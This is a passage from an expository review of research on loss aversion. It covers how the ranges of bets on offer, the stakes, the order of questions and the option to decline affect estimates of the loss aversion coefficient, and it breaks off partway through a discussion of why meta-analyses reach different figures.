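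Ruggeri and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not answer all the criticisms of loss aversion, and that the effects they replicated are informative "irrespective of loss aversion". Later they write that the results uphold "by default, some principles of loss aversion", which overstates the findings unless the principle is only that people judge outcomes from a reference point. The survey asked about loss aversion directly only to find out whether people had heard of it or thought it was true. A third had heard of it, and this made little difference to their choices.

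Columbia University's press release, *Global study confirms influential theory behind loss aversion* (2020), blurred the distinction further by defining loss aversion as preferring small guaranteed outcomes to larger risky ones, which is risk aversion.

A direct test would have required at least one mixed gamble, preferably for a small sum. A symmetric bet at the 1979 stakes would have been hard to interpret, because someone who refuses to risk a month's household income may just be worried about paying the bills. Ruggeri and colleagues set out to repeat the original problems, so they had no reason to add a mixed gamble. Their replication in 19 countries therefore did not test the 1979 statement that most people dislike symmetric bets. Other researchers have tested it with small sums and often found no such dislike.

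## How the range of amounts on offer changes the result

Whether people turn down a small symmetric bet depends partly on the other bets they see alongside it. In a typical measurement of λ, participants accept or refuse each of 64 to 256 coin flips, and the researcher chooses the sizes of the gains and losses. Many researchers make the largest gain twice the largest loss, and that choice may push the estimate of λ towards 2.

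### Why the gains are often twice the losses

The best-known version of this design is a brain-imaging experiment that Tom, Fox, Trepel and Poldrack published in *Science* in 2007. Gains went up to $40 and losses up to $20, and the median λ was 1.93. *Losing my loss aversion* (Rakow, Cheung and Restelli, 2020) reports that the team chose these ranges because earlier studies had found people to be "roughly twice as sensitive to losses as to gains".

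The choice makes practical sense, because a researcher learns little about λ from someone who refuses nearly everything. Suppose a person with a λ of 2, who values money linearly, is offered bets that combine every whole-dollar gain from $5 to $20 with every whole-dollar loss from $5 to $20. This person accepts only 30 of the 256 bets. If all the gains are doubled, the person accepts 120, refuses 120 and is indifferent to the other 16.

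Researchers still set the range of gains at double the range of losses. In *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration* (2026), participants judged 144 coin flips with gains of 200 to 640 Taiwan dollars and losses of 100 to 320. If the range affects people's choices, a researcher who expects a λ of 2 may build a task that produces that value.

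### Judging an amount by its rank

Decision by sampling, a theory that Stewart, Chater and Brown proposed in 2006, suggests why the range might matter. According to the theory, people value an amount of money by comparing it with others that come to mind, especially recent ones, rather than on a fixed scale. Its value to them is the share of those other amounts that it exceeds. If the amounts in mind are $5, $10, $20, $25 and $50, then $12 exceeds two of the five and has a value of 2/5. In this theory, people compare gains with other gains and losses with other losses.

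Now suppose that the losses in a task are spread evenly up to $20 and the gains evenly up to $40. A loss of $10 is larger than half of the losses, so its value is 0.5. A gain of $10 is larger than only a quarter of the gains, so its value is 0.25. The loss seems twice as large as the gain, and only a gain of $20 can match it. In general, a person is indifferent to a coin flip when the gain and the loss have the same rank:

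gain / largest gain = loss / largest loss

λ = gain / loss = largest gain / largest loss

The theory therefore predicts a λ of 2 for the 2007 design, close to the 1.93 the team found. It predicts a λ of 1 if gains and losses cover the same range, and 0.5 if losses go up to $40 and gains to $20. It can also explain loss aversion outside the laboratory. Small payments out of a bank account are more common than small payments in, so a given sum ranks higher among debits than among credits.

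### One task with four ranges

Walasek and Stewart (2014) tested these predictions in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*. They recruited 358 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and randomly assigned each to one of four conditions. The conditions combined two ranges of gains, $6 to $20 and $12 to $40, with the same two ranges of losses. Each participant accepted or refused 64 hypothetical coin flips, one for every pairing of eight gains with eight losses. They estimated λ by logistic regression, including a constant to account for any general reluctance to bet.

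They excluded the 5% of participants whose answers fitted the model worst and another 17 who became less likely to accept bets as the bets improved, leaving 323. They then repeated the experiment exactly with 423 new people and kept 382.

A third experiment, with 88 people from the University of Warwick's participant pool, used real money. Each person received £6 and judged 256 bets, with ranges that started slightly lower, at $5 or $10. The experimenter then picked one bet at random and, if the participant had accepted it, played it for a tenth of its value. Walasek and Stewart kept 82 of the 88 participants. The table gives the median λ in each condition, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

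| Largest gain / largest loss | Predicted λ | First online experiment | Exact repeat | Laboratory, real money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 / $20 | 2 | 1.79 (1.55–2.00) | 1.59 (1.42–1.81) | 1.81 (1.45–2.14) |
| $20 / $20 | 1 | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) | 1.01 (1.00–1.08) | – |
| $40 / $40 | 1 | 1.02 (1.00–1.09) | 1.02 (1.00–1.04) | 1.23 (1.03–1.48) |
| $20 / $40 | 0.5 | 0.88 (0.81–1.00) | 0.81 (0.75–0.87) | 0.93 (0.79–1.00) |

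When the range of gains was twice the range of losses, as is usual, the typical participant looked loss averse. When the ranges were equal, the typical participant showed no loss aversion online and only weak loss aversion in the laboratory. When the range of losses was twice the range of gains, the median loss aversion coefficient fell below 1, though only the exact replication had a confidence interval wholly below 1. This reversal was also much weaker than the theory predicted.

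Walasek and Stewart tested more extreme ranges in a further online experiment, analysing data from 401 of the 429 participants. One range was again $6 to $20, but the other was three times as large, from $18 to $60. The median λ was 2.28 when the gains had the larger range, compared with a prediction of 3, and 1.01 when the losses had it, compared with a prediction of one third. Walasek and Stewart suggest that people offered the larger losses saw so many terrible bets that they may have refused most of them or changed how they decided.

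### The objection that each group saw different bets

Quentin André and Bart de Langhe rejected Walasek and Stewart's conclusion in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal* (2021). They pointed out that each condition used a different set of bets to measure λ. The design therefore lacked measurement invariance, which means using the same measure for every group. Comparing λ across the conditions is like comparing two classes by their marks when one class sat a harder exam.

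Changing the range of bets can change the estimated λ even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose someone values every sum, won or lost, by its square root, and judges each bet without regard to the others in the set. This person's true λ is 1. Because the square-root curve flattens as sums grow, each extra dollar adds an average of 0.144 units of value over losses of $6 to $20 but only 0.102 over gains of $12 to $40. Walasek and Stewart's regression treats value as proportional to money, so this difference can appear as a λ of about 1.41. Swapping the ranges gives an estimate of about 0.71 for the same person. The distortion shrinks as choices become less noisy, but it runs in the same direction as the published results.

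André and de Langhe simulated three models of choice in which λ also appeared to vanish or reverse. They then re-analysed Walasek and Stewart's data using only the bets that every condition shared, and found no significant difference in λ. That comparison used little data, however, because the four online conditions had only three amounts in common ($12, $16 and $20), which makes nine shared bets out of 64. In the experiment with extreme ranges, the only possible shared bet was to win or lose $18.

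### The reply and what survives

In their 2021 reply, Walasek and colleagues conceded that comparing λ across different sets of bets was a mistake. But they also counted how often people accepted the bets that the sets had in common, and found large differences between conditions. People accepted the same coin flip more often when the rest of the set had a wide range of losses than when it had a wide range of gains. Fixed preferences cannot produce that result, whatever the shape of the value function, because the bet is the same. Walasek and colleagues argued that none of the three models could explain it either, since only decision by sampling made an amount's value depend on the other amounts in the task.

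Their larger concession was that λ is not a reliable measure of loss aversion. They took an existing set of risky choices, split it in half at random and estimated each person's λ from each half. People's ranks in one half did not predict their ranks in the other. Chance variation in people's answers explained only part of this. The rest arose because the two halves contained different questions, and real choices depart from prospect theory in ways that affect λ differently in each set.

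Loss aversion is hard to estimate partly because a general reluctance to bet can look like it, as explained earlier. In *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual’s Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*, Walasek and Stewart (2021) demonstrated this with simulated participants. When the true λ was 2.25 and the task had 100 bets, the estimate was below 1.99 in 30% of cases and above 2.62 in another 30%. The number of bets accepted was far more reliable, but researchers cannot tell from it why people refused the others.

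The title's warning about individuals is fair, though the simulations give less reason to doubt estimates for groups. For a simulated person with a λ of about 1.26 who faced 64 bets, the middle half of the estimates spanned only 0.21. Random error of that size matters much less in the median of a hundred people. But averaging does not remove the error from fitting the wrong model, which is the problem André and de Langhe identified.

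André and de Langhe (2021) were not persuaded by the acceptance counts. In their rejoinder, *How (Not) to Test Theory With Data*, they argued that researchers should look for results that only their theory predicts, should not ignore results that contradict it, and should fix a flawed experiment. The contradictory result they had in mind concerns how often people refuse equal bets as the stakes rise. Decision by sampling predicts more refusals at higher stakes when gains have the wider range, because a $12 loss then ranks 43 percentage points higher than a $12 gain, and a $20 loss ranks 71 points higher than a $20 gain. When losses have the wider range, the same gaps favour the gain, so refusals should become rarer as the stakes rise. In a footnote to the manuscript of their reply, Walasek and colleagues acknowledge that André and de Langhe found no difference between conditions in how fast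 refusals rose with the stakes. This is a serious problem for the theory, because the result comes from the same simple counts that the reply relies on.

The claim of Walasek and Stewart's that has survived best is that people's willingness to take a given bet depends on the other bets on offer. These experiments do not show that λ itself changed or that loss aversion comes from ranking, which is André and de Langhe's strongest point. The reversal has held up least well. In *Context-Dependent Sensitivity to Losses* (2018), Walasek and Stewart re-analysed their four experiments using the share of possible bets that people would probably accept, and found a reversal only in the exact repeat.

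The results for equal ranges are more robust, because they do not depend on comparing different sets of bets and any curvature affects gains and losses alike. By the same measure, online participants in these conditions would accept 46% to 48% of bets, where 50% means neutrality. Participants playing for real money would accept only 32%, which is much more cautious than you would expect from their λ of 1.23. A symmetric design also does not always bring λ down to 1. The median was 1.29 in a symmetric condition in Walasek and Stewart's 2018 experiments, and Zhao and colleagues found 1.5 when gains and losses both ran from $1 to $10.

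Doubled gains therefore cannot explain all measured loss aversion. They also cannot explain Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 in the same way, because the students in that study set the required prizes themselves. But a λ near 2 from a task with doubled gains is weak evidence that people weigh losses twice as heavily as gains. For this reason, one later re-analysis, discussed below with the meta-analyses, includes only symmetric designs.

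### The same people on two days

Rakow and colleagues repeated the range experiment and looked at how the stakes in one session affected judgements in the next. On the first day, 154 volunteers each judged 64 coin flips. Either the gains ran from 24 to 80 and the losses from 12 to 40, or the other way round. The amounts were in pence for some people and pounds for others. At least a day later, 109 of them returned and judged a set from one of the three combinations of range and unit they had not yet seen.

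The median λ was 1.36 with wide gains and 0.85 with wide losses on the first day, and 1.41 and 0.79 on the second. These estimates have the flaw that André and de Langhe described, but Rakow and colleagues also counted how often people accepted three bets that appeared in every set. In each of these bets, the possible gain equaled the possible loss, at 24, 32 or 40. On the first day, people accepted them 30% of the time when the other bets had wide gains and 66% when the other bets had wide losses. On the second day, the rates were 29% and 53%. This is good evidence for the surviving claim from a different laboratory.

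Changing pence to pounds multiplied the stakes by 100 but had no significant effect on λ within a session. That result probably understates the role of stakes, because Rakow and colleagues could not calculate λ for people who refused every bet, most of whom were judging bets in pounds with a wide range of losses. On the first day, participants as a whole, including those who refused every bet, accepted 55% of the equal bets in pence but only 41% of those in pounds.

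The previous session's stakes appeared to matter more. People who had judged pence on the first day had a geometric mean λ of about 1.5 on the second, compared with about 0.9 for people who had judged pounds. One possible explanation is that an ordinary sum looks large after a day of pennies and small after a day of pounds. Rakow and colleagues treat the finding as provisional because they had not set out to test it. Some of the difference may also come from the second day's stakes, because nobody repeated a condition. Two of the three remaining sets of amounts were in pounds for people who had started with pence, compared with one of three for people who had started with pounds.

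Decision by sampling does not obviously predict an effect of earlier stakes, because remembering larger sums should lower the rank of current gains and losses alike, leaving their ratio much the same. The theory more clearly predicts an effect of the earlier range. Rakow and colleagues found none, but their assignment rule could have hidden one. People who had first seen a wide range of gains were more likely to see a wide range of losses the next time, which would have pushed λ in the direction opposite to the predicted effect.

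Individual differences in loss aversion partly persisted from the first day to the second. Participants' λ values on the two days correlated at 0.30, though the correlation between their ranks was only 0.16, too weak to distinguish from zero. A model that combined a person's first λ, the earlier stakes and the current range explained 25% of the variation in λ on the second day. Of those 25 percentage points, 12 were explained only by the first λ, eight only by the current range and five only by the earlier stakes.

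### Is it rank that matters?

In an evenly spaced list, an amount that ranks high is also near the top of the range, so none of these experiments can separate rank from range. Walasek and Stewart tried to separate them in 2018 by keeping the range fixed and bunching the amounts towards one end. In one condition, for example, £16 ranked fifth of seven among the losses but third of seven among the gains. Across three experiments, bunching changed the share of bets people would accept by 7 to 12 percentage points in the direction that decision by sampling predicts, but the predicted change was 54 points. In the same paper, they repeated the original range comparison with new participants and found a difference of 8 points, against a prediction of 50. The median λ was 1.58 with wide gains and 1.34 with wide losses, so loss aversion weakened but did not disappear. They suggest that amounts people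 remember from everyday life dilute the effect of the ones they see in the task.

A stricter test found no effect of rank. Forsgren, Frimanson and Juslin (2025) registered their plan in advance for *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model* and analysed the choices of 728 people. Participants first made 60 choices involving either mostly low or mostly high sums, with the same overall range. Everyone then faced the same six choices between a safer and a riskier option. Participants chose the riskier option 45% of the time after seeing mostly low sums and 44% of the time after seeing mostly high sums. The data favoured no effect over an effect by about 12 to 1. This is strong evidence against the ranking mechanism in choices of this kind. However, the options offered only gains, so the experiment could not measure loss aversion. Both groups also saw the same range,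 so range may still matter for some other reason.

Efficient coding is one such reason. A brain cell can fire only so fast, so cells that respond to money may adjust their sensitivity to the amounts on offer, much as the eye adjusts to bright light. If gains vary widely, each extra dollar of gain would produce a smaller response. Brochard and Daunizeau (2024), in *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts*, built this idea into a simulated neural network. The network weighed losses more heavily when gains had the wider range, weighed the two equally when the ranges were equal, and weighed gains more heavily when losses had the wider range. They then re-analysed data from two groups of 54 people. Both groups faced possible losses of $5 to $20, but possible gains ran from $5 to $20 in one group and from $10 to $40 in the other. Loss aversion gradually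 adapted to the range of gains during the task. The two groups saw different bets, so the objection about measurement applies again, but a fixed value curve cannot easily explain a gradual change.

People may also judge each bet as a whole against the others on offer. An even chance of winning or losing $20 would then look poor among bets that mostly favour the player and attractive among bets that mostly do not. Or people may feel that they ought to accept a reasonable number of bets, and so take the best of a bad set. Either habit would change how often they accept the shared bets without changing how they value a dollar gained or lost.

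In the three experiments in *Absolute and relative stability of loss aversion across contexts* (Spektor, Kellen and colleagues, 2024), people chose between two gambles rather than accepting or refusing one. Each person saw one set of amounts designed to encourage loss aversion and another designed to encourage gain seeking. In one experiment, participants chose the riskier gamble 55% of the time with the set designed to encourage loss aversion and 62% of the time with the other. The set they had seen first made a bigger difference than the one they were currently seeing. Spektor and colleagues describe the effect of context as somewhat inconsistent, but they found that people who were more loss averse than others with one set tended to remain so with the other. Researchers can therefore reasonably use this kind of task to rank people by loss aversion, even though each person's estimate depends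 partly on the amounts offered.

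## Small stakes, the order of questions and the option to do nothing

If loss aversion is a general trait of how people value outcomes, it should appear in small bets as well as large ones. Critics argue that it appears mainly for large losses, which people have good reason to avoid whatever their λ. Small bets are therefore the key evidence in this dispute, but people's answers to them also depend on the order of the questions and on whether they can decline to play.

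### Why ruinous losses prove little

Refusing to risk the rent money may be ordinary prudence, as Gal and Rucker argued, but needing the rent can also make people gamble. Suppose someone owes $1,000 in rent on Friday. With $1,200 in the bank, they would be sensible to refuse a coin flip to win or lose $500. With $800, they would be sensible to accept one for $200 if it were their only chance of paying the rent. A researcher who inferred λ from these choices would call the same person loss averse in the first case and not in the second, when the choices differed only because of how much the person had relative to the rent.

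Biologists use this reasoning, called risk-sensitivity theory, to explain how animals look for food. An animal should avoid a gamble if a safe option meets its needs and take the gamble if nothing else will. *The attention–aversion gap* (Lejarraga, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues, 2019) applies the theory to people. Someone who needs $10,000 for an urgent heart transplant may prefer a 10% chance of $10,000 to a sure $2,000, although the gamble is worth only $1,000 on average. The paper suggests that people generally pay more attention to losses than to gains, but that their choices are loss averse only in some circumstances. It also cites a review by Yechiam and Hochman, in which only four of 24 studies of symmetric gambles found loss aversion on average.

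Neither need nor, by Rabin's argument, the ordinary curvature of wealth can explain why someone would refuse an even bet for $5.

### When people refuse a small bet

In one experiment in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (Ert and Erev, 2013), 46 students in Israel could choose either nothing or an even chance of winning or losing 100 sheqels, about $27. They faced the same choice with 10 sheqels at stake, and one randomly selected problem counted for real money. Only 22% took the larger bet, but 48% took the smaller one.

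The students were also more cautious at high stakes when no option involved a loss. When they chose between a sure 100 sheqels and an even chance of 200 or nothing, 26% gambled, compared with 43% when the amounts were a tenth as large. λ plays no part in choices between gains, so general risk aversion, rather than loss aversion that vanishes at low stakes, probably explains much of the extra caution at high stakes.

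How the option to do nothing was presented also affected whether people took a bet. In another experiment, Ert and Erev described the 10-sheqel bet as 1,000 agoras, the same sum in smaller units. When asked whether they wanted to play, 32% of students said yes, but 49% of the same students took the bet when asked to choose between it and zero. The outcomes are identical, so λ cannot explain the difference. Declining in the first question means leaving things as they are, which people may prefer for reasons unrelated to losses. With the amounts in sheqels, however, the wording made no difference, and 52% to 53% took the bet either way. Ert and Erev suggest that large numbers confuse people or push them towards simple rules.

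The other gambles on offer also affected choices, as in the experiments on ranges. Students chose between a small symmetric bet for 2 sheqels and a larger one for 10. When the larger bet was the least attractive of seven risky options, 34% chose it, and 62% chose it when it was in the middle.

Long sessions can also produce caution. Students who made 90 choices between gambles with similar average payoffs started out neutral toward risk but avoided it more as the session went on. Overall, they took the riskier option 41% of the time, compared with 50% in a separate experiment that mixed in some clearly better and worse gambles. Ert and Erev speculate that people adopt a shortcut, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, when it saves effort and barely lowers their expected payoff. Fitting a model to those choices could therefore give a λ above 1 even if the students were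 mainly tired of calculating.

Ert and Erev also compared published estimates of λ, which ranged from 0.78 in a study with real payoffs of up to $8 to 2.61 in one with amounts of up to €10,000. This is weaker evidence, because the studies differed in much more than their stakes, and another study with payoffs of up to $8 found a λ of 1.38.

### How small losses feel

Researchers have also tested Kahneman and Tversky's claim about aggravation and pleasure by asking people to rate imagined gains and losses. Mellers and Yin (2023) call the results "decidedly mixed" in *Reference Point Theory*.

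Harinck, Van Dijk and colleagues (2007), in *When Gains Loom Larger Than Losses*, found that loss aversion reversed for small sums. One group rated gains and another rated losses on a scale from −100 to +100. Gains had the stronger effect for sums from 10 cents to €2, while losses did at €50. They suggested that this happens because people want to feel good and can easily talk themselves out of minding a small loss.

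McGraw, Larsen, Kahneman and Schkade objected in 2010 that researchers cannot use such scales to compare the two feelings. A person rating a loss may compare it only with other losses, so a −20 from one group need not be as intense as a +20 from another. They recommended asking each person to judge gains and losses together. When they did this for a gain and a loss of $200, the loss had the stronger effect.

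In *Is loss-aversion magnitude-dependent?*, Mukherjee, Sahay and colleagues (2017) used the recommended method with smaller sums. They asked 60 people in India to imagine winning or losing from 5 to 500 rupees (very roughly 25 cents to $25 in local buying power) on a coin flip. For each sum, people said whether the gain or the loss would affect their feelings more. At 5 rupees, 78% expected no difference, 15% chose the gain and 7% chose the loss. At 500 rupees, 10% expected no difference, 25% chose the gain and 65% chose the loss.

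With such a coarse question, many people may answer "the same" for 5 rupees because neither outcome matters to them, which would hide a real but tiny difference. But that cannot explain the results of an earlier experiment, in which Mukherjee and colleagues had people rate each gain and loss from 0 to 4. At 5 rupees, 31% rated the gain higher and only 5% rated the loss higher.

Even 500 rupees did not always count as a large sum. When another group imagined price changes on a product that cost 5,100 rupees, 56% said a 500-rupee saving would affect them more than an equal increase, and 39% said the increase would affect them more. This result may partly reflect the change from coin flips to shopping, but it suggests that people judge the size of a loss against other sums they have in mind.

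Ratings are also easy to sway. Ert and Erev describe a study in which people wearing eye-tracking glasses rated losses as more intense than gains, but the difference disappeared once the researchers told them that the glasses could detect lies, perhaps because people habitually exaggerate their losses. None of these ratings yields a λ for choices, but they give little support to the idea that small losses hurt more than small gains please.

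### Car buyers and millionaires

*Moderating Loss Aversion* (Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) is the most ambitious defence of loss aversion at small stakes. Its five samples included 17,720 people and were far more varied than the usual groups of students.

The first sample was 360 recent car buyers in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. Interviewers asked whether they would accept each of six hypothetical coin flips, with a prize of €6 and losses that rose from €2 to €7. Mrkva and colleagues calculated λ by dividing €6 by the smallest loss each person refused. The mean was 1.12, which is significant but very weak loss aversion, and 52% of the buyers had a λ above 1.

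The other four samples were surveys of American households with 17,360 respondents in total. In 2010, the survey offered a prize of $20 against losses from $2 to $25. In 2012, 2014 and 2016, it offered $100 against losses of $10, $25, $50 and $100. Only about 5% would accept an even bet to win or lose $20, and about 4% would accept one to win or lose $100. The median λ was 2.0 in all four surveys.

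That agreement with the traditional figure comes partly from the gaps between the losses in the lists. Someone who accepts a $25 loss for a $100 prize but refuses a $50 loss could have a λ anywhere between 2 and 4, and the scoring rule records the lower limit. The surveys therefore found strong caution but could not distinguish a λ of 2.1 from one of 3.9.

More than 3,000 respondents were millionaires, and they were about as cautious as everyone else. Only 21% of them would risk $15 to win $20. Fear of ruin is unlikely to explain this. But a millionaire may also refuse a hypothetical $20 bet because it isn't worth the bother, and in this survey refusing meant leaving things as they were.

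Mrkva and colleagues also found that older people had a higher λ in every sample. In the household surveys, λ was lower among people with more education and slightly lower among those who managed the family finances or considered themselves sophisticated investors. Together, these characteristics explained only 2% to 9% of the differences in loss aversion between people. Car buyers who knew a lot about one feature, such as fuel economy, were less loss averse for that feature but not for others.

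They argue that people without settled values work out their preferences on the spot and tend to think first about what they might lose. The results fit this account but are correlational, so they do not establish that knowledge reduces loss aversion.

### Changing the list of questions

In *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, Zeif and Yechiam (2022) suspected that the lists themselves produced much of the caution. They recruited about 400 people for each of six studies on Prolific, the research website that Ruggeri and colleagues also used.

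They first repeated the original tasks and found loss aversion again. Only 23% of participants accepted an even bet to win or lose $6, and 7% accepted one for $100. With the losses in their original increasing order, the mean λ for the $6 prize was 1.59, well above the European car buyers' 1.12. So the online participants were not unusually willing to take risks when they answered the same questions.

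When a list of bets starts with a small loss and the losses steadily increase, participants may think the first bet is the right answer. Zeif and Yechiam gave half the participants the same bets in random order. For the $6 prize, the mean λ was 1.59 with increasing losses and 1.32 with random order. For the $100 prize, order made no significant difference.

**Unequal gains and losses.** Most losses in the original lists were smaller than the prize, so careless answers can look like loss aversion. In the $100 list, λ comes out as 10, 4, 2 or 1 depending on where a person starts refusing, or as 0 if the person accepts everything. Someone who picked a stopping point at random would average 3.4. In their second study, Zeif and Yechiam kept the order random but centred the losses on the prize, so that people could win $6 or lose $4, $5, $6, $7 or $8. With the original accept-or-reject wording,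 the mean λ was 1.00, compared with 1.32 for the unequal list in random order.

The new list is also biased, because someone who refuses every bet scores only 1.5 (6/4) however loss averse they are, compared with 3 on the old list. Responses to the even bet for $6 are better evidence because they don't depend on the scoring. Across both wordings in the second study, 51% of people accepted that bet.

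**The option to decline.** Half the participants in the second study chose between the bet and an option labelled "get 0", which made it less obvious that declining was the status quo option. This lowered the mean λ for the $6 prize from 1.00 to 0.84. The effect was smaller than the effect of the amounts, and it appeared for the $100 prize too. Mrkva and colleagues had reasonably argued that a preference for the status quo could not fully explain loss aversion, because several earlier studies had found loss aversion in choices between two gambles.

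Some participants happened to see the even bet first, before any other bet could influence them. Of these people, 53% accepted the $6 bet, even with the original unequal amounts. This group probably had only about 33 people, but later studies pointed in the same direction.

Other changes did not restore loss aversion. Calling the bet an investment or a lottery made no difference. When the $6 bets were for real money, 69% of people accepted the even bet, although any losses came out of $8 the researchers had just given them. The correlation between λ and the gap between people's selling and buying prices was 0.16, down from 0.55 in the original research. The link with age appeared in only one of the studies.

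The size of the stakes did matter. In one study, 64% accepted an even bet for $10, 50% accepted one for $20 and 35% accepted one for $40. Mean λ was 1.16 for the $40 prize and about 1.5 across the studies with a $100 prize. The five studies with balanced amounts in random order, which included 2,001 people in total, found no loss aversion at $20 or below. *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, records the outcome as "mixed", which is accurate because the original format did reproduce the original result.

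### The same λ at €10 and €2,000

Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, object that accepting an even bet does not prove a person's λ is 1. In the 1992 version of prospect theory, people may give an even chance more weight when it leads to a gain than when it leads to a loss. If the weights are 0.5 for the gain and 0.4 for the loss, a person with a λ of 1.25 and linear utility is indifferent between accepting and rejecting an even bet of any size.

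Their method removes the weights without having to estimate them. In the small-stakes version, it starts with three questions about coin flips:

1. What loss L makes a flip that wins €10 or loses L as good as nothing?
2. What sure gain g is as good as a flip that wins €10 or nothing?
3. What sure loss l is as bad as a flip that loses L or nothing?

With v as the full value of an amount, including λ, the answers give:

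w⁺v(10) + w⁻v(−L) = 0

v(g) = w⁺v(10)

v(−l) = w⁻v(−L)

Substituting the second and third lines into the first gives v(g) = −v(−l), so the sure gain and the sure loss balance. Bleichrodt and L’Haridon then estimate λ as g/l. If a person's answers were a sure gain of €4 and a sure loss of €3, λ would be 1.33.

They used this method with students in Rotterdam and analysed the answers of 242. One group answered questions based on a €10 prize and the other on a €2,000 prize. All the money was hypothetical. For coin flips, the median λ was 1.24 at small stakes and 1.35 at large ones. For bets with unknown odds, the medians were 1.33 and 1.44. An alternative calculation based on Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 definition gave similar figures. All the estimates were significantly above 1, and the differences between stakes were not significant.

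The title slightly overstates the result. Individual estimates varied widely, so a comparison of two groups of about 120 people could easily miss a modest effect of stakes. When Bleichrodt and L’Haridon fitted a line to the median answers, the coefficient for coin flips rose from 1.41 at small stakes to 1.68 at large ones, a significant difference. But loss aversion clearly persisted for bets of around €10.

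### Why two careful teams disagree

Probability weights cannot be the whole explanation, because the two groups of participants gave different answers to nearly the same simple question. The table shows how many people took an even bet in each study.

| Study | Amount won or lost | Money | Took the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ert and Erev | 10 sheqels (about $2.70) | Real | 48% |
| Ert and Erev | 100 sheqels (about $27) | Real | 22% |
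| Zeif and Yechiam, original lists | $6 | Hypothetical | 23% |
| Zeif and Yechiam, balanced lists | $6 | Hypothetical | 51–52% |
| Zeif and Yechiam, balanced lists | $6 | Real | 69% |
| Zeif and Yechiam, balanced lists | $10 | Hypothetical | 64% |
| Zeif and Yechiam, balanced lists | $40 | Hypothetical | 35% |
| Bleichrodt and L’Haridon | €10 | Hypothetical | 24% |
| Bleichrodt and L’Haridon | €2,000 | Hypothetical | 20% |

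Nearly two-thirds of the online participants took a $10 bet, but only a quarter of the Rotterdam students took a €10 bet. The students may simply have been more cautious. Of the students in the small-stakes group, 68% also preferred a sure €5 to an even chance of €10 or nothing, a choice that involves no losses. Chapman and colleagues also found that University of Pittsburgh students were less willing than the general public to risk a loss.

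The studies also gave participants different sums to compare. The Rotterdam students saw either small or large amounts, so €10 may have seemed substantial. The people who accepted the $10 bet saw it among bets for $40, which may have made it seem trivial. This cannot explain the result of the real-money study, though, because all its bets had a $6 prize and most people still accepted the even bet.

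Zeif and Yechiam acknowledge a third possibility, that people find "get 0" dull. Suppose someone values money linearly, has a λ of 1.25 at every stake and finds playing as attractive as an extra $5. At $10, the prize and the fun are worth 15 and the loss counts for 12.5, so the person plays. At $20 both sides equal 25, and at $40 the loss counts for 50 against 45, so the person declines. This matches the majority choices at those three stakes, even though λ never changes. A liking for play would also distort the Rotterdam method. It would raise g but leave l unchanged, because the larger loss L that people accepted in the first question would cancel out their enjoyment in the third. This would inflate λ, most of all at small stakes.

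One of Ert and Erev's experiments avoids this problem by making both options gambles. They asked 72 students to choose between an even bet for 10 sheqels and an even bet for 20, with any losses coming out of money they had earned in another experiment. The students could not decline to play, and any fixed enjoyment of gambling applied to both bets. If people give equal weight to the chances of winning and losing, anyone with a constant λ above 1 should choose the smaller bet, but 58% chose the larger one. This is the best evidence here against loss aversion at very small stakes, though 72 people are too few to rule out a weak effect.

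Bleichrodt and L'Haridon suggest repeating their study with smaller sums, since loss aversion might disappear somewhere between €2.50 and €10. A decisive experiment would also give the same people both kinds of question, with money they had earned and prizes from €1 to €25. Researchers would recruit students and online workers, and randomly assign each person to see either one level of stakes or several. If loss aversion fades, g/l should fall towards 1 at the smallest stakes, and people should stop preferring the smaller of two even bets. If λ stays near 1.3 while people accept more of the small bets, something other than the weight of losses is changing their choices. If the students refuse the same €10 bet that the online workers accept, the two teams' results differ mostly because they studied different people.

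## Why the meta-analyses disagree

The meta-analyses each pool dozens of studies, but their estimates of λ are almost as far apart as those from single experiments. Brown and colleagues put the mean at 1.955. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2024), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, put it at 1.31. Yechiam and Zeif (2025), in *Loss Aversion Is Not Robust*, re-analysed Brown and colleagues' data and got 1.07. Chance explains little of this disagreement. The three teams used different rules to choose which estimates to average, and those rules shaped the results.

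### Weights, shrinkage and heterogeneity

A meta-analysis needs two numbers from each study: an estimate of λ and its standard error (SE), which measures how far the estimate is likely to differ from the true value by chance. Larger samples give smaller standard errors. In a fixed-effect analysis, researchers assume that every study measures the same λ, and they weight each estimate by 1/SE². An estimate with a standard error of 0.2 counts 25 times as much as one with a standard error of 1.

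A random-effects analysis allows each study to have a true λ of its own, because the people, stakes and questions differ. These true values vary around an overall mean, λ₀, with a standard deviation called τ. The weight becomes:

weight = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

Brown and colleagues estimated τ at 0.746 in their simplest model. With that much variation between studies, the more precise estimate in the example gets only 2.6 times the weight of the other. With four times as many participants, its standard error would fall to 0.1, but its weight would rise by only 5%.

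The model also pulls each estimate towards the overall mean, which statisticians call shrinkage:

revised λ = (1 − ω) × reported λ + ω × λ₀

ω = SE² / (SE² + τ²)

Suppose that two studies both report a λ of 3, the first with a standard error of 0.2 and the second with a standard error of 1, and that the overall mean is 1.81. The model lowers the first estimate to 2.92 and the second to 2.23, because a result as imprecise as the second could easily be that high by chance.

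Nearly all the variation in loss aversion estimates is heterogeneity, meaning that it reflects real differences between studies. Among the estimates with standard errors, Brown and colleagues attribute 84% of the variation to differences between papers, 15% to differences between estimates in the same paper, and less than 1% to sampling error.

Because heterogeneity is so high, all but the least precise studies get nearly equal weight, and the pooled mean is close to a simple average of the included estimates. Including or excluding a type of study can therefore change the pooled mean more than adding a few very large studies.

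### What went into the 1.955

Brown and colleagues searched a database of scientific papers in the summer of 2017 and got 1,547 results. They read the 714 that looked relevant, asked an economists' mailing list for more, and ended up with 607 estimates from 150 papers, 20 of them unpublished. Their main rule was to include every empirical paper that estimated a coefficient of loss aversion (λ). They left out studies that only compared buying and selling prices, because most of the researchers had not set out to estimate λ.

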